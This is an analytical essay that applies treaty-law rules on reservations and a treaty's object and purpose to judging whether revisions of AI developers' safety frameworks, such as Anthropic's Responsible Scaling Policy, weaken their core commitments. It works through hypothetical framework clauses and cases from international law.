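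The Commission's commentary calls this method the most successful of the scholarly ones but reports that it performed poorly. Buffard and Zemanek tried it on five treaties or groups of treaties, including the UN Charter, the Vienna Convention itself and the general human rights conventions. They admitted that in four of the five they could not determine the object and purpose objectively and simply. The method worked only for human rights treaties on specific subjects, such as the convention on discrimination against women, and their article ended by calling the concept an enigma.

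Scholars have kept looking for a procedure for identifying a treaty's object and purpose. Kritsiotis cites a 2010 article by D. S. Jonas and T. N. Saunders, subtitled "Three Interpretative Methods", but still describes the concept as elusive.

The two-stage method may suit safety frameworks better than it suits the UN Charter. A framework usually covers one subject, as the treaties in the successful group did, and has an introduction explaining what the developer is doing. In the second stage, the reviewer should notice if the introduction overstates the framework, for example by describing it as a strict limit on dangerous models when the operative sections contain only plans and reports. The reviewer should also notice if the introduction is vague but the operative sections contain firm duties.

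### How broadly to state the purpose

A treaty's purpose can be stated at several levels, and each gives a different result. Kritsiotis shows that the text of the Genocide Convention and the 1951 opinion allow many answers besides suppressing genocide. The title refers to prevention and punishment, and the preamble refers to international cooperation. The Court mentioned the survival of human groups and the confirmation of elementary moral principles, and inferred from the object and purpose that as many states as possible should take part.

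A broad statement of a treaty's purpose excludes almost no reservations. If the Convention's purpose is simply to suppress genocide, a state could drop most of the enforcement articles and claim that it still shared the aim. A narrow statement excludes too many. Sreenivasa Rao, another member of the Commission, warned in 2005 that minor provisions can become essential because they put the essential ones into effect. An interpreter who takes that reasoning to its limit will treat the whole text as the purpose and allow no reservations. The United Nations commentary criticises some writing on human rights treaties for coming close to this.

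States have an incentive to state a treaty's purpose at the level of generality that suits them. When Pakistan joined the 1997 convention against terrorist bombings, it declared that the convention would not apply to struggles for self-determination against foreign occupation. A number of governments considered this contrary to the convention's purpose, which they described as suppressing such bombings "irrespective of where they take place and of who carries them out". Their reading may well have been correct, but including "who carries them out" in the purpose was enough to make Pakistan's declaration incompatible with it.

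A reviewer of a safety framework can reduce this risk by writing down the framework's purpose before looking closely at the revision. The best level of generality is usually the one the developer used when it had no particular change to defend. If the developer has ever explained what would stay the same while other things changed, that explanation is especially good evidence, because it shows which parts the developer considered essential.

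### Two descriptions of the same policy

These choices matter a great deal for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, because the company has kept the title since 2023 but introduced the policy very differently in May 2025 and July 2026.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy is | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" |
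| Main aim | Keep risks below acceptable levels | Identify and manage risks, and aim for the models' benefits to the world to exceed their costs |
| Role for other companies | A possible prototype for their own policies | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Attitude to change | "iterative" | "a living document" |

The title helps very little. "Responsible Scaling" implies that the company will keep building larger models but with some restraint, which fits both versions.

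If the reviewer takes the 2025 text as the baseline, its broadest plausible purpose is to manage catastrophic risks from AI. Almost any later version would satisfy that, including one with no pause commitment. The narrowest purpose is to apply the particular tests and safeguards in the text. A purpose that narrow would have blocked many routine changes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. A purpose that included the three-month interval would have ruled out that change.

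The commitment in the table, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, lies between these. Thresholds, tests and schedules can change as long as that condition remains. There is good evidence for this reading. Anthropic put the commitment in both the executive summary and the introduction. When it made a major update in October 2024, the company told readers in the change log that this part of the policy would stay, describing a more flexible approach to assessing risk "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models unless" it had adequate safeguards.

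The operative sections of the 2025 version support the same reading. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train models of comparable or greater capability, and would pause any training run that reached that level. If it could not find adequate interim protections, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model).

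A developer would have two reasonable replies. One is that the 2025 introduction lists "several purposes" right after the commitment, and the commitment is not among them. The listed purposes are to guide Anthropic's own procedures and to inform the public of its plans, and Anthropic also hoped to give other companies a prototype and perhaps help regulators. On this reading, which follows the French distinction between object and purpose, the commitment is what the policy contains rather than one of its purposes. The textual point is fair, but it does not fully separate the purposes from the commitment. The internal procedure was for "investigating and mitigating these risks", and the plans to be made public included the commitment. Without its central commitment, the policy would also have given other companies a different prototype.

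The other reply relies on a footnote in which Anthropic reserved the possibility of lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The commitment therefore had an exception concerning competition from at least 2025. The reviewer should include it in the statement of purpose, since leaving it out would hold Anthropic to more than it had promised. But the exception required a specific event, and Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. These conditions suggest that the commitment applied the rest of the time.

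The reviewer could then state the purpose as preventing catastrophic harm by making the training and deployment of dangerous models conditional on adequate safeguards, with a narrow exception for when competitors act recklessly. The July 2026 introduction would support a different purpose, closer to managing catastrophic risks openly and weighing them against benefits in an industry where other companies may not cooperate. Anthropic writes that the newer approach "represents a change from our previous RSP", so a reviewer does not have to infer that the two differ.

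### Which version is the baseline

A treaty reservation doesn't change the treaty's text, so a reviewer can still compare it with the original preamble. An AI developer, however, can rewrite its framework's statement of purpose in the same update that removes a commitment. If the reviewer took the purpose from the new text, nearly every revision would pass, because it would be compared with itself. The reviewer therefore has to take the purpose from a source other than the revised text.

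One option is to take the document's purpose from its first published version, which records the promise that earned the developer whatever trust it received. This fixed starting point also protects against gradual erosion, because the reviewer can assess the combined effect of all later changes. The Commission's 2007 commentary raises a similar question about treaties: whether several reservations that are each acceptable could together become incompatible with a treaty's purpose.

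The case against relying on the first version is that the developer usually wrote it with the least knowledge. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British international lawyer, argued that a treaty's object and purpose can develop "as experience is gained in the operation and working of the convention". The Commission mostly agreed that purposes evolve. Koskenniemi gave the example of the treaty that created the European Economic Community. It began as a customs union treaty, and the Community's court later read it as a source of fundamental rights. Holding every developer to its first version would also be hardest on those that promised the most at the start.

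The version immediately before the revision avoids these problems. It reflects what the developer has learned, it is the text that customers, employees and governments were reading when it changed, and it is the simplest to apply. But each version then becomes the standard for the next. Anthropic revised its policy four times between its February 2026 rewrite and 8 July. A reviewer who compared version 3.4 only with version 3.3 would find little to object to, because version 3.3 was already a voluntary framework. The comparison would leave out whatever the February rewrite did to the earlier commitment. A developer could get any change through by making it in stages, or by making it once and waiting for the next update.

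A third approach is to fix the purpose in advance, as the Convention on Biological Diversity does by stating its objectives in Article 1. A developer could put a purpose clause in its framework and make that clause harder to amend than the rest. The reviewer would then not have to decide how broadly to state the purpose in the middle of a dispute. But the developer would write the clause, and a cautious company would choose something as vague as "managing risk". A regulator could supply stricter wording, but that wording might govern a different document. Anthropic, for example, already uses separate compliance frameworks to deal with the specific definitions in laws such as California's Senate Bill 53.

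Where no purpose clause exists, the most defensible baseline is the last version that a reviewer has examined and found compatible. If no reviewer has examined any version, the baseline should be the first one. This rule lets updates that pass review move the baseline forward, so a developer isn't tied to its earliest ideas, but it prevents an unexamined rewrite from becoming the standard for judging later changes. The rule has some support in treaty practice, since according to the 2007 commentary, third parties may assess a reservation even years after a state made it. The drawback is that a new reviewer would begin with a backlog. A new reviewer of Anthropic's framework, for example, would have to start with the September 2023 version and work forward.

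By the company's account, that would not change the stated purpose much. In May 2025 it described the 2023 policy as the same public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. A reviewer should still check this description against the 2023 text, because the company wrote it later and has an interest in showing continuity.

### Whether revisability is one of the purposes

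In July 2026 Anthropic wrote, "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." If one purpose of the policy is to allow its own revision, a developer could argue that no revision is contrary to its purpose.

The claim about the past is partly right, because the 2025 version was clearly not meant to be final. In it, Anthropic called its approach iterative, said it could not predict which safeguards would suit models far more advanced than those of the time, and set out a procedure for changing the policy.

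But the 2025 passage on iteration is mostly about measures. Anthropic said that it would test its models regularly and "adjust our safeguards accordingly", and that it would look for ways to "improve and strengthen" the framework. That describes a policy that changes to control risk better. The July 2026 version adds another reason for updating, based on experience with an industry where the risks depend on many developers. A reviewer should read that reason into the earlier text only as far as the footnote on competitors supports it. What the company wrote in 2023 or 2025 is stronger evidence of its intention at the time than a 2026 statement about what it had always intended.

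The 1951 opinion shows how to handle a purpose that could displace the others. The Court counted wide participation in favour of allowing reservations but did not let it override the Genocide Convention's central aim. Revisability can have the same status in a safety framework. It is a reason to state the purpose broadly enough for tests and thresholds to change, and it should count in the developer's favour when a revision replaces one safeguard with another. Unless a clause expressly says so, it does not justify removing whatever the revisions were supposed to improve.

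Anthropic accepts a limit of this kind elsewhere in the same document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, is also open to change, but the company says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. This commits Anthropic only to trying, and it covers only the roadmap, but it shows that a developer can keep a document open to change while treating some reasons for changing it as bad.

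## Testing whether a change is incompatible

Once a reviewer has written down a framework's purpose and chosen a baseline version, they can compare the revision with both. The test comes from Guideline 3.1.5 of the Guide to Practice. In the text from the Centre for International Law, a reservation is incompatible if it meets all three conditions: it affects an essential element of the treaty, that element is "necessary to its general tenour", and the effect "impairs the raison d'être of the treaty".

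The hypothetical clauses in this section belong to one imaginary framework. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and sets a danger threshold for each. It requires tests every six months and a yearly outside audit of the results. It also contains the pause commitment from the earlier example, in its original "will halt" form. The reviewer has stated the framework's purpose as preventing catastrophic harm by allowing dangerous models to be trained and deployed only if adequate safeguards are in place.

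### The three conditions

The International Law Commission (2007) explained the conditions in its commentary on the draft guideline. The draft had "general thrust" where the final text has "general tenour".

An essential element can be a norm, a right or an obligation, and it may extend beyond a single article. The Commission's example is Article I of the 1955 Treaty of Amity between the United States and Iran, which sets an objective for the rest of that treaty. The Commission concluded that a reservation excluding such an article would certainly impair an essential element. In the imaginary framework, the pause commitment is a single sentence, but it depends on the thresholds and on the tests that detect whether they have been crossed. A developer can damage the element by editing the sentence, the thresholds or the tests.

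The general tenour is the balance of rights and obligations in the treaty, or the general concept behind it. The Commission tried "general framework", "general structure" and "overall structure" before it chose "general thrust", because it wanted the treaty to be assessed as a whole and not too rigidly. A provision can be valuable without supporting the rest of the document. If the imaginary framework gave staff a confidential channel for safety concerns and the developer closed it, they would lose something important, but the thresholds and the pause commitment would still work.

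The last condition is that the reservation impairs the treaty's reason for existing. The Commission chose "impair" over "vitiate", so a reservation can fail without destroying that reason. Germany's objection to Viet Nam's reservation to Article 6 of the 1988 convention on drug trafficking shows how a government argues this point. Germany said the reservation went against the principle that a state must either prosecute suspects or extradite them. It then linked that principle to Article 2, which gives the convention's aim as cooperation against international trafficking. A reviewer of a safety framework can argue the same way, from the edited clause to the principle it serves and then to the framework's stated purpose.

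The conditions overlap more than their wording suggests. The Commission called them inseparable, and its explanation of "essential element" refers to the other two. In practice, the reviewer has to judge how much the document depends on the element and how badly the change damages it.

Some members of the Commission thought the threshold for incompatibility was too high and would let too many reservations through. Most replied that every reservation excludes or modifies something, so a broad definition of object and purpose would leave states little room to make any. The Commission did soften the wording by replacing stronger terms with "necessary" and "impair". It also admitted that the guideline "indicates a direction rather than establishing a clear criterion", and added guidelines on common types of reservation to compensate. The majority's argument rests partly on the wish for wide participation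 in treaties, which matters little for safety frameworks, so anyone adapting the test could reasonably set a lower threshold.

Two clauses show the range, even with the bar where the Commission left it:

- **"The developer will test its models every nine months."** This passes in most cases. The tests are part of an essential element, but a longer interval does limited damage unless the developer's models improve so quickly that they often cross a threshold between tests.
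- **"If a model crosses a threshold before the required safeguards are ready, the developer will consider halting training."** This fails. The duty to halt is what makes training conditional on safeguards, and no other clause does the same work.

### Vague changes and open-ended discretion

Guideline 3.1.5.2 requires a state to word a reservation so that others can understand it and judge whether it is compatible. Several reservations to the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) do not meet this requirement. The International Law Commission took its examples from the United Nations' register as of the end of 2005.

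Mauritania accepted every part of CEDAW that was "not contrary to Islamic Sharia". Saudi Arabia made a similar reservation citing the norms of Islamic law, and Pakistan made one that gave priority to its constitution. Denmark objected that such general reservations were "of unlimited scope and undefined character". The United Kingdom objected that a general reference to national law did not show other parties how far a state had accepted the convention. Seven other European governments also objected.

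The Commission was concerned that nobody could tell what Mauritania had agreed to, not that Mauritania had relied on religious law. It thought a vague reservation falls within Article 19(c) because other states cannot assess whether it is compatible, even though it may turn out to be. It hesitated to call such reservations automatically invalid and recommended a "reservations dialogue", in which other states press the reserving state to clarify or narrow its statement.

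The Maldives first promised to comply with CEDAW except for provisions "which the Government may consider contradictory" to the principles of sharia. After several states objected, it narrowed the reservation, but Germany objected again and Finland criticised the new version. The original wording was also flawed because it let the government decide what its own exception covered.

A reservation can be vague even if it names a single article. In a correction to its final commentary, the International Law Commission (2021) replaced an example with Malta's reservation to Article 13 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which concerns the expulsion of foreigners. Malta endorsed the article's principles but said it "cannot comply entirely" with the article in the present circumstances. Malta did not say which part it could not follow or what would have to change before it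 could comply fully. According to the 2007 commentary, no state had objected to this reservation, so a lack of objections is poor evidence that a statement is clear.

Specific wording makes a reservation possible to assess, but it does not settle the result, and other states may still object. Iraq relied on sharia in a reservation to Article 16 of CEDAW, but it identified the article and the rule it meant to apply. One scholar thought Iraq's rule was more favourable than the convention's own. Mexico, the Netherlands and Sweden still objected.

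The same distinction works well for frameworks:

- **"The pause commitment does not apply to training runs that only test safeguards, on isolated computers with no outside users."** This probably passes. The reviewer can identify the runs it covers, and the commitment still governs the models that the developer builds for use.
- **"The developer endorses the testing schedule but cannot fully meet it at present."** The reviewer should send this back, as with Malta's reservation, and ask which tests the developer will miss and until when.
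- **"The developer may depart from this framework where circumstances warrant."** The reviewer should send this back too, and reject it if the developer will not narrow it. Every duty in the document would otherwise last only as long as the developer wished.

Rejecting the third clause outright goes further than the Commission's cautious position on vague reservations. This is justified because a vague revision, unlike a reservation, changes the text itself.

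### Changes that defer to the author's own rules

States often make reservations to protect their domestic law, and some governments object to this on principle. Spain and several other states objected when Canada made its compliance with a 1991 convention on environmental impact assessment depend on Canadian legislation. Finland has relied on the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention that a state may not use its own law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty.

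The International Law Commission found this reasoning unconvincing. Article 27 applies to obligations a state has already accepted, whereas a reservation determines which obligations it accepts. The European Convention on Human Rights even allows a state to make a reservation when a law already in force conflicts with one of the Convention's provisions. The Commission was concerned that a state might use domestic law as "a cover for not actually accepting any new international obligation".

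At the Vienna conference in 1968, Peru proposed an express ban on reservations that made a treaty subject to national law "in a general and indeterminate manner". Delegates rejected the proposal by 44 votes to 16, with 26 abstentions. The record contains few reasons for the vote, but Italy thought the object and purpose test already covered such reservations.

Guideline 3.1.5.5 now allows a state to protect only specific rules that are in force when it makes the reservation, not laws it might pass later. The reservation must also leave the treaty's essential elements and general tenour unaffected. The guideline's final text does not mention the treaty's raison d'être, so on a literal reading it makes a reservation easier to find incompatible than guideline 3.1.5 does.

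A developer's internal policies are the closest equivalent to domestic law, since the developer writes them and can change them. Public law is different because the developer has to obey it anyway and cannot rewrite it, so a clause that makes a framework "subject to applicable law" does little harm.

Suppose the imaginary framework also requires the developer to keep test records for two years. A reviewer might then see two revisions:

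- **"This framework applies to the extent consistent with company policy."** This fails. It resembles Mauritania's reservation, with the further problem that the developer could adopt a new policy the next day and remove any commitment without touching the framework.
- **"Until 31 March, the developer will keep test records for 90 days under its current retention policy."** This probably passes. It refers to one existing rule, affects record-keeping, and has an end date.

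An end date makes an exception easier to accept. Estonia and Lithuania each gave themselves one year to bring certain laws into line with the European Convention. When they joined CEDAW, Cyprus and Malawi promised to change their laws, and both did. A reviewer can reasonably be more lenient with a temporary exception than a permanent one, as long as the developer cannot keep postponing the end date.

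### Commitments described as absolute

Some human rights treaties contain rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. Guideline 3.1.5.4 bars a reservation to one of these rights unless it is compatible with the treaty's essential rights and obligations. Whoever assesses compatibility must consider the importance the parties gave the right by making it impossible to suspend.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights explained the distinction in a 1983 advisory opinion on the death penalty. A reservation that let a state suspend the right to life would be incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights, but one that restricted only certain aspects of the right and left its basic purpose intact might be allowed. Denmark drew a similar line when it objected to two United States reservations to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including one on the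 death penalty for crimes committed by people under eighteen. It considered them general departures from two of the covenant's most basic rights.

Suppose a framework says, "Under no circumstances will the developer share the weights of a model above the biological threshold." The developer then adds an exception for a government laboratory that will test the model on isolated computers. This exception should pass because it is narrow and helps to control the risk. An exception "where the board considers it necessary" should fail because it makes an absolute promise discretionary. A reviewer should demand a better justification for weakening the promise because the words "under no circumstances" show that the developer once considered it especially important, though they don't rule out every later exception.

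Under guideline 3.1.5.3, a state may make a reservation to a treaty provision that repeats customary law. The state stays bound by the customary rule. A paragraph in a framework might similarly repeat a legal duty to report serious incidents. If the developer deletes the paragraph, the duty remains, so the deletion alone does not defeat the framework's purpose. The reviewer would need to check that the law covers everything the deleted paragraph covered.

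### Commitments that depend on each other

When a treaty protects many rights, almost any single right can look dispensable. Guideline 3.1.5.6 requires the assessor to consider how far the treaty's rights and obligations depend on each other, how important the affected provision is to the whole, and how much the reservation affects the treaty. The 2007 draft covered only general human rights treaties, but the final text covers any treaty with many interdependent rights and obligations, which makes it easier to apply to safety frameworks.

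The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in a general comment on reservations that each of the covenant's many articles, and their interplay, secures its objectives. The International Law Commission pointed out that, read literally, this would rule out a general reservation to any of the rights, and that neither the states nor the Committee had gone that far. Many states have made reservations to the adoption articles of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example. The Commission quotes a scholar who found it difficult to call adoption so fundamental to that convention that these reservations defeat its purpose.

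The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the formula in guideline 3.1.5 when considering a state's reservation to the right to freedom of religion in the African Charter. The reservation concerned only the freedom to practise religions that the state did not recognise. The Commission described the Charter's purpose as protecting and promoting human and peoples' rights. It reasoned that freedom of religion, though fundamental, did not embody the general purpose of the whole Charter, and contrasted it with Article 2, which concerns the enjoyment of every right in the Charter.

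This reasoning has the usual weakness of a broadly stated purpose, since a state could exclude one right after another and defend each reservation separately. The contrast with Article 2 is more useful, because it directs attention to provisions on which all the others depend. In a safety framework, these are often definitions:

- **"Covered models are those that the developer offers to the public."** This fails if the baseline version covered every model the developer trained. It looks like a drafting change, but it removes internal models from all the thresholds, the tests and the pause commitment.
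- **"The cyberattack threshold no longer covers harmless attacks on the developer's own test systems."** This passes, since it affects one small aspect of one risk.
- **"This framework no longer covers cyberattacks."** The African Commission's reasoning would favour the developer, because two of the three risks remain. But a third of the framework's subject matter is a much greater loss than one aspect of one right in a long charter. The reviewer should reject this revision unless the developer can show that cyberattacks no longer pose a catastrophic risk or that an equally strict rule covers them elsewhere.

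### Substance and enforcement

The 1951 opinion left open whether a state could exclude the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Rwanda had done so by reservation, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo argued that the reservation was invalid. On 3 February 2006 the Court upheld it. The Court found that the reservation, which excluded only one method of settling disputes, concerned jurisdiction and "does not affect substantive obligations relating to acts of genocide themselves".

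The decision was consistent with the Court's decisions in 1999, which gave effect to similar reservations by Spain and the United States in cases Yugoslavia brought against them. The International Law Commission added that such reservations are very common and that states' objections to them follow no steady pattern.

Judges Higgins, Kooijmans, Elaraby, Owada and Simma wrote in a joint separate opinion in the Rwanda case that the principle might not be absolute, and that a reservation to a dispute settlement clause could defeat a treaty's purpose in some situations. The Court's wording allows for this, because the Court limited its conclusion to the circumstances of the case.

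The United Arab Emirates had also excluded Article IX, and in May 2025 the Court found in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* that it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. It rejected Sudan's request for interim measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven. The close second vote is weak evidence that the Court may depart from the Rwanda ruling, because a judge could oppose ending the case so early without thinking that the reservation was incompatible.

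Guideline 3.1.5.7 follows the Court's approach. A reservation to a clause on dispute settlement or monitoring is not in itself incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, unless the clause is essential to the treaty's reason for existing. The reservation is also incompatible if the very purpose of the treaty is to set up a dispute settlement or monitoring mechanism and the state tries to exempt itself from it for obligations it had already accepted.

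Trinidad and Tobago's reservation to the first Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights illustrates the second exception. The protocol lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Trinidad and Tobago excluded complaints about prisoners sentenced to death, and argued that its duties under the covenant remained the same. The Committee held the reservation invalid in *Rawle Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago*. Leaving the duties unchanged did not save the reservation, because the protocol existed to enforce them.

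A state can also disable a mechanism indirectly. When East Germany ratified the Convention against Torture, it said it would pay its share of the supervising committee's expenses only for activities it recognised as within the committee's powers. Luxembourg objected that this would inhibit the committee's work in a way incompatible with the convention's purpose. Fifteen other states objected on the same grounds, and the Commission agreed. Although a clause about expenses is hardly central to a treaty on torture, the committee could not work without money.

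Negotiators sometimes accept a power only because a check comes with it. The Vienna Convention contains new rules on when treaties are invalid or come to an end, and Article 66 sets out procedures for settling disputes about those rules. When some states made reservations to Article 66, the United Kingdom objected that the conference had accepted the new rules only because these procedures came with them.

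To apply these distinctions to a framework, a reviewer first has to separate its substance from its enforcement. Capability tests look like monitoring, but they belong to the substance, because the duty to halt arises only when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. The outside audit is closer to Article IX, since all the developer's duties would remain if the audit ended. The following revisions would come out differently:

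- **"The developer will no longer test for biological capabilities."** This fails even if the pause commitment stays in the text, because nothing would trigger it for that risk.
- **"The developer will pay for the audit only where it considers a risk credible."** This fails for the same reason as East Germany's declaration. The auditor would keep its role on paper but lose the means to examine the risks that the developer dismisses.
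- **"The developer may continue training above a threshold if it judges interim safeguards sufficient."** This fails if the baseline version also required the auditor's agreement. The auditor's agreement was the condition on which the developer held that power.
- **"The annual outside audit will end."** On the reasoning in the Rwanda case, this passes.

A reviewer shouldn't accept the last result automatically. Rwanda remained legally bound not to commit genocide, and other states could still protest if it did. But a framework may have no legal force, and outsiders may have no other way to learn whether the developer follows it. Then the audit is arguably essential to the framework's raison d'être, which would bring it within the first exception in guideline 3.1.5.7. The deletion is easier to accept if a regulator has the power to inspect the same records.

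### One change and the sum of many

A developer can also weaken its framework through a series of small changes that each pass the test. Treaty law provides little guidance here because the International Law Commission raised the question of combined reservations but did not answer it.

In April 1995, the Human Rights Committee reviewed the first report by the United States under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It regretted the number and reach of the country's reservations, declarations and understandings. It believed that, taken together, they were meant to ensure that the United States had accepted only what was already its own law. The Committee called two of the reservations incompatible but did not hold that the whole set was. Its comment supports looking at the combined effect of reservations, but does not settle whether individually acceptable reservations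 can be incompatible as a group.

The problem is more serious for frameworks, because a state makes most of its reservations once, while a developer can keep revising. Suppose the developer of the imaginary framework makes five revisions over two years:

| Revision | The developer's reason |
|---|---|
| Tests take place every nine months instead of every six | Staff need time for more thorough tests |
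| The biological threshold rises from "substantial help" to "decisive help" | The old wording produced false alarms |
| Models for internal use get a lighter set of tests | Fewer people have access to them |
| Required safeguards must block "most" misuse instead of "nearly all" | The old standard was too hard to measure |
| The chief executive, rather than a safety committee, decides whether safeguards are ready | One person should be clearly responsible |

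A reviewer might approve each of these separately, though the second and fourth would need good evidence. Together they could allow the developer to train a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, discover this months later than it would have before, and continue with safeguards that would have been inadequate under the first version. The most practical way to find such an effect is to list the conduct that the first version prohibited and check whether the developer may now do it. Counting edits is less useful because twenty harmless updates can leave every prohibition in place.

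The baseline rule proposed earlier has a gap because each approved revision becomes the starting point for the next. The reviewer should keep the statement of purpose fixed when the baseline moves, and compare every revision with the first version that passed review. This second comparison should allow for learning, so replacing a poor test with a better one should not count against the developer in later reviews.

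Cumulative review can seem unfair to the developer, because the revision that fails may be the smallest in the series. In the table, the reviewer might reject the transfer of authority to the chief executive only because of the four changes before it. The developer could respond by strengthening another part of the framework, for example by restoring the six-month tests. The reviewer would then compare the new combination with the earlier version.

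## Who decides compatibility in treaty law

The three conditions for incompatibility leave room for disagreement, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies them. Under treaty law, each party can judge a reservation for itself, a court can judge it if a case comes before it, and the expert committees that supervise human rights treaties claim the power too. Pellet and Müller, in *Reservations to Human Rights Treaties*, trace this overlap to the lack of a compulsory procedure for binding third-party rulings. They accept that without one, states will judge each other's reservations one by one and subjectively.

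### Acceptance, objection and silence

Article 20 of the Vienna Convention sets out how other states can respond to a reservation, with special rules for some reservations. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises needs no acceptance. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and its object and purpose show that every party must apply it in full, all the parties must accept the reservation. If the treaty sets up an international organisation, the organisation's competent organ must accept it. Under guideline 2.8.10 of the Guide to Practice, that organ cannot accept by staying silent, but admitting the reserving state as a member counts as acceptance.

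For other treaties, each contracting state chooses how to respond to a reservation. If it accepts the reservation, the treaty applies between it and the reserving state as modified by the reservation. A single acceptance also makes the reserving state a contracting state. If it objects, the treaty normally still applies between the two, but under Article 21(3) the provisions the reservation concerns do not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". An objecting state that does not want the treaty to apply between them at all must say so definitely before it would otherwise take effect.

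Under Article 20(5), a state is considered to have accepted a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of being notified of it, or by the time it joins the treaty itself, whichever is later. The guidelines in the Centre for International Law text require an objection to be in writing and say it should give reasons as far as possible. They also provide that a late objection lacks some of the effects of a timely one. A state can withdraw an objection at any time, and is then presumed to have accepted the reservation, but it can never withdraw an acceptance. Nearly all these rules favour the reserving state.

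Under a 1962 draft by the International Law Commission, a state that objected to a reservation as incompatible with the treaty had no treaty relations with the reserving state unless it said otherwise. The Vienna conference adopted a Soviet proposal to reverse that presumption. A government can therefore declare that a reservation defeats a treaty's purpose and still have the treaty in force with the reserving state, as many governments have done.

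### One reservation, two answers

A hypothetical treaty bans a toxic pesticide and lets inspectors visit any factory that could make it. State A joins with a reservation that exempts its state-owned factories from inspection.

State B thinks the treaty's purpose is the ban, and that inspections are one of several ways to check compliance. It considers the reservation compatible and does not respond. State C thinks the purpose is a ban that the parties can verify, because nobody would have given up the pesticide on trust. It considers the reservation incompatible and objects. The results are as follows:

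| Response to State A | Does the treaty apply with A? | Must A open its state-owned factories? |
|---|---|---|
| B stays silent for twelve months | Yes | No |
| C makes a simple objection | Yes | No |
| C objects and refuses treaty relations | No | No |

B and C have applied the same test to the same text and reached opposite conclusions, and Article 20 does not require either to reconsider. If C refuses treaty relations, the treaty is in force between A and B but not between A and C, an outcome the dissenting judges predicted in 1951.

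State A also keeps inspectors out of its state-owned factories whatever C does, because the reservation removes a duty and an objection cannot restore it. An objection makes more difference if the reservation changes a duty. Suppose the treaty requires A to admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice, and A's reservation replaces this with 30 days. Between A and B, the 30-day period applies. If C makes a simple objection, neither period applies between A and C, because A never agreed to 24 hours and C never agreed to 30 days. Pellet and Müller note in a separate chapter on objections that the reserving state then gets less than it wanted.

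Some objecting states have also tried to exclude articles that the reservation did not cover. C might reply that, without inspections of the state-owned factories, it will not share the safer chemicals that another article obliges it to supply. States have objected in this way to reservations to the Vienna Convention itself, excluding other articles closely linked to the one reserved. The Commission decided in 2010 that the reserving state must at least acquiesce in such an exclusion, and gave that state twelve months to refuse treaty relations on the new terms.

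The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of many treaties, so he receives the documents by which states join and notifies the other parties. He takes no position on whether a reservation is permissible. In June 2009, Pakistan joined the convention against the financing of terrorism with reservations to three articles, and the Secretary-General announced that the convention would enter into force for Pakistan on 17 July. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, at least one other state first had to accept Pakistan's reservations, either expressly or by twelve months' silence. The Secretary-General does not wait for that acceptance, because he finds it hard to imagine that every other party would both object and refuse treaty relations. This is a sensible way to run a register, but a state's appearance on the list of parties is no evidence that anyone has examined its reservation.

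### Permissibility and opposability

All the results in the table assume that A was free to make its reservation. Lawyers disagree about whether that is a separate question. In its 2006 commentary, the International Law Commission called this controversy central to the law of reservations and described two schools of thought.

Supporters of permissibility hold that the law bars an incompatible reservation whatever other states think of it. Derek Bowett, a British international lawyer, called permissibility "the preliminary issue". In his view, a lawyer resolves it by interpreting the treaty, regardless of whether other parties find the reservation acceptable on policy grounds. Supporters of opposability hold that a reservation's effect depends on how each other state responds. José María Ruda, an Argentine lawyer and judge, wrote that its validity "depends solely on the acceptance of the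 reservation by another contracting State". In his view, Article 19(c) only guides governments on which reservations to accept.

The case for permissibility starts with the text of Article 19, which allows a state to formulate a reservation "unless" one of three exceptions applies. Incompatibility is the third. If another state's acceptance could cure an incompatible reservation, that exception would have no legal effect of its own. The same opening words also introduce all three exceptions. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who had led the Commission's work on the draft, told the Vienna conference that a state could not accept a reservation that the treaty itself prohibits. The Commission later found no reason to treat an incompatible reservation differently. Bruno Simma, a former member of the Commission, and Gleider Hernández go further, arguing that the Convention's rules on acceptance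 and objection do not apply to impermissible reservations.

Supporters of opposability can also cite the word "formulate" in the text. The drafters chose it, and rejected a Chinese proposal to use "make", because a reservation does not take effect when a state merely announces it. Waldock explained that the question was whether a reservation could be "made" before the other interested states had assented to it, which makes assent central. The Commission reads "formulate" as requiring both assent and compliance with Article 19. That reading fits the text better, but it shows that the wording alone does not decide the matter.

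The 1951 opinion also supports the opposability school, because the Court told each state to appraise reservations "individually and from its own standpoint". The vagueness of the test supports the school too. In 1951 the Commission doubted that anyone could do more than subjectively separate the provisions that belong to a treaty's object and purpose from the rest. If that doubt is right, governments' responses are the only facts a lawyer can observe.

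State practice is the opposability school's best evidence. Governments often call a reservation incompatible and then add that their objection does not prevent the treaty from applying between the two states. If the law barred the reservation, it would be odd to treat it as part of a working treaty relationship. Pellet and Müller, who support permissibility, call the practice "surprising and debatable". They rely on Sweden's argument, made at the United Nations on behalf of the Nordic countries, that Article 21 describes the effects of reservations that Article 19 allows. An incompatible reservation is invalid, so it never has those effects, regardless of how the objecting state words its objection.

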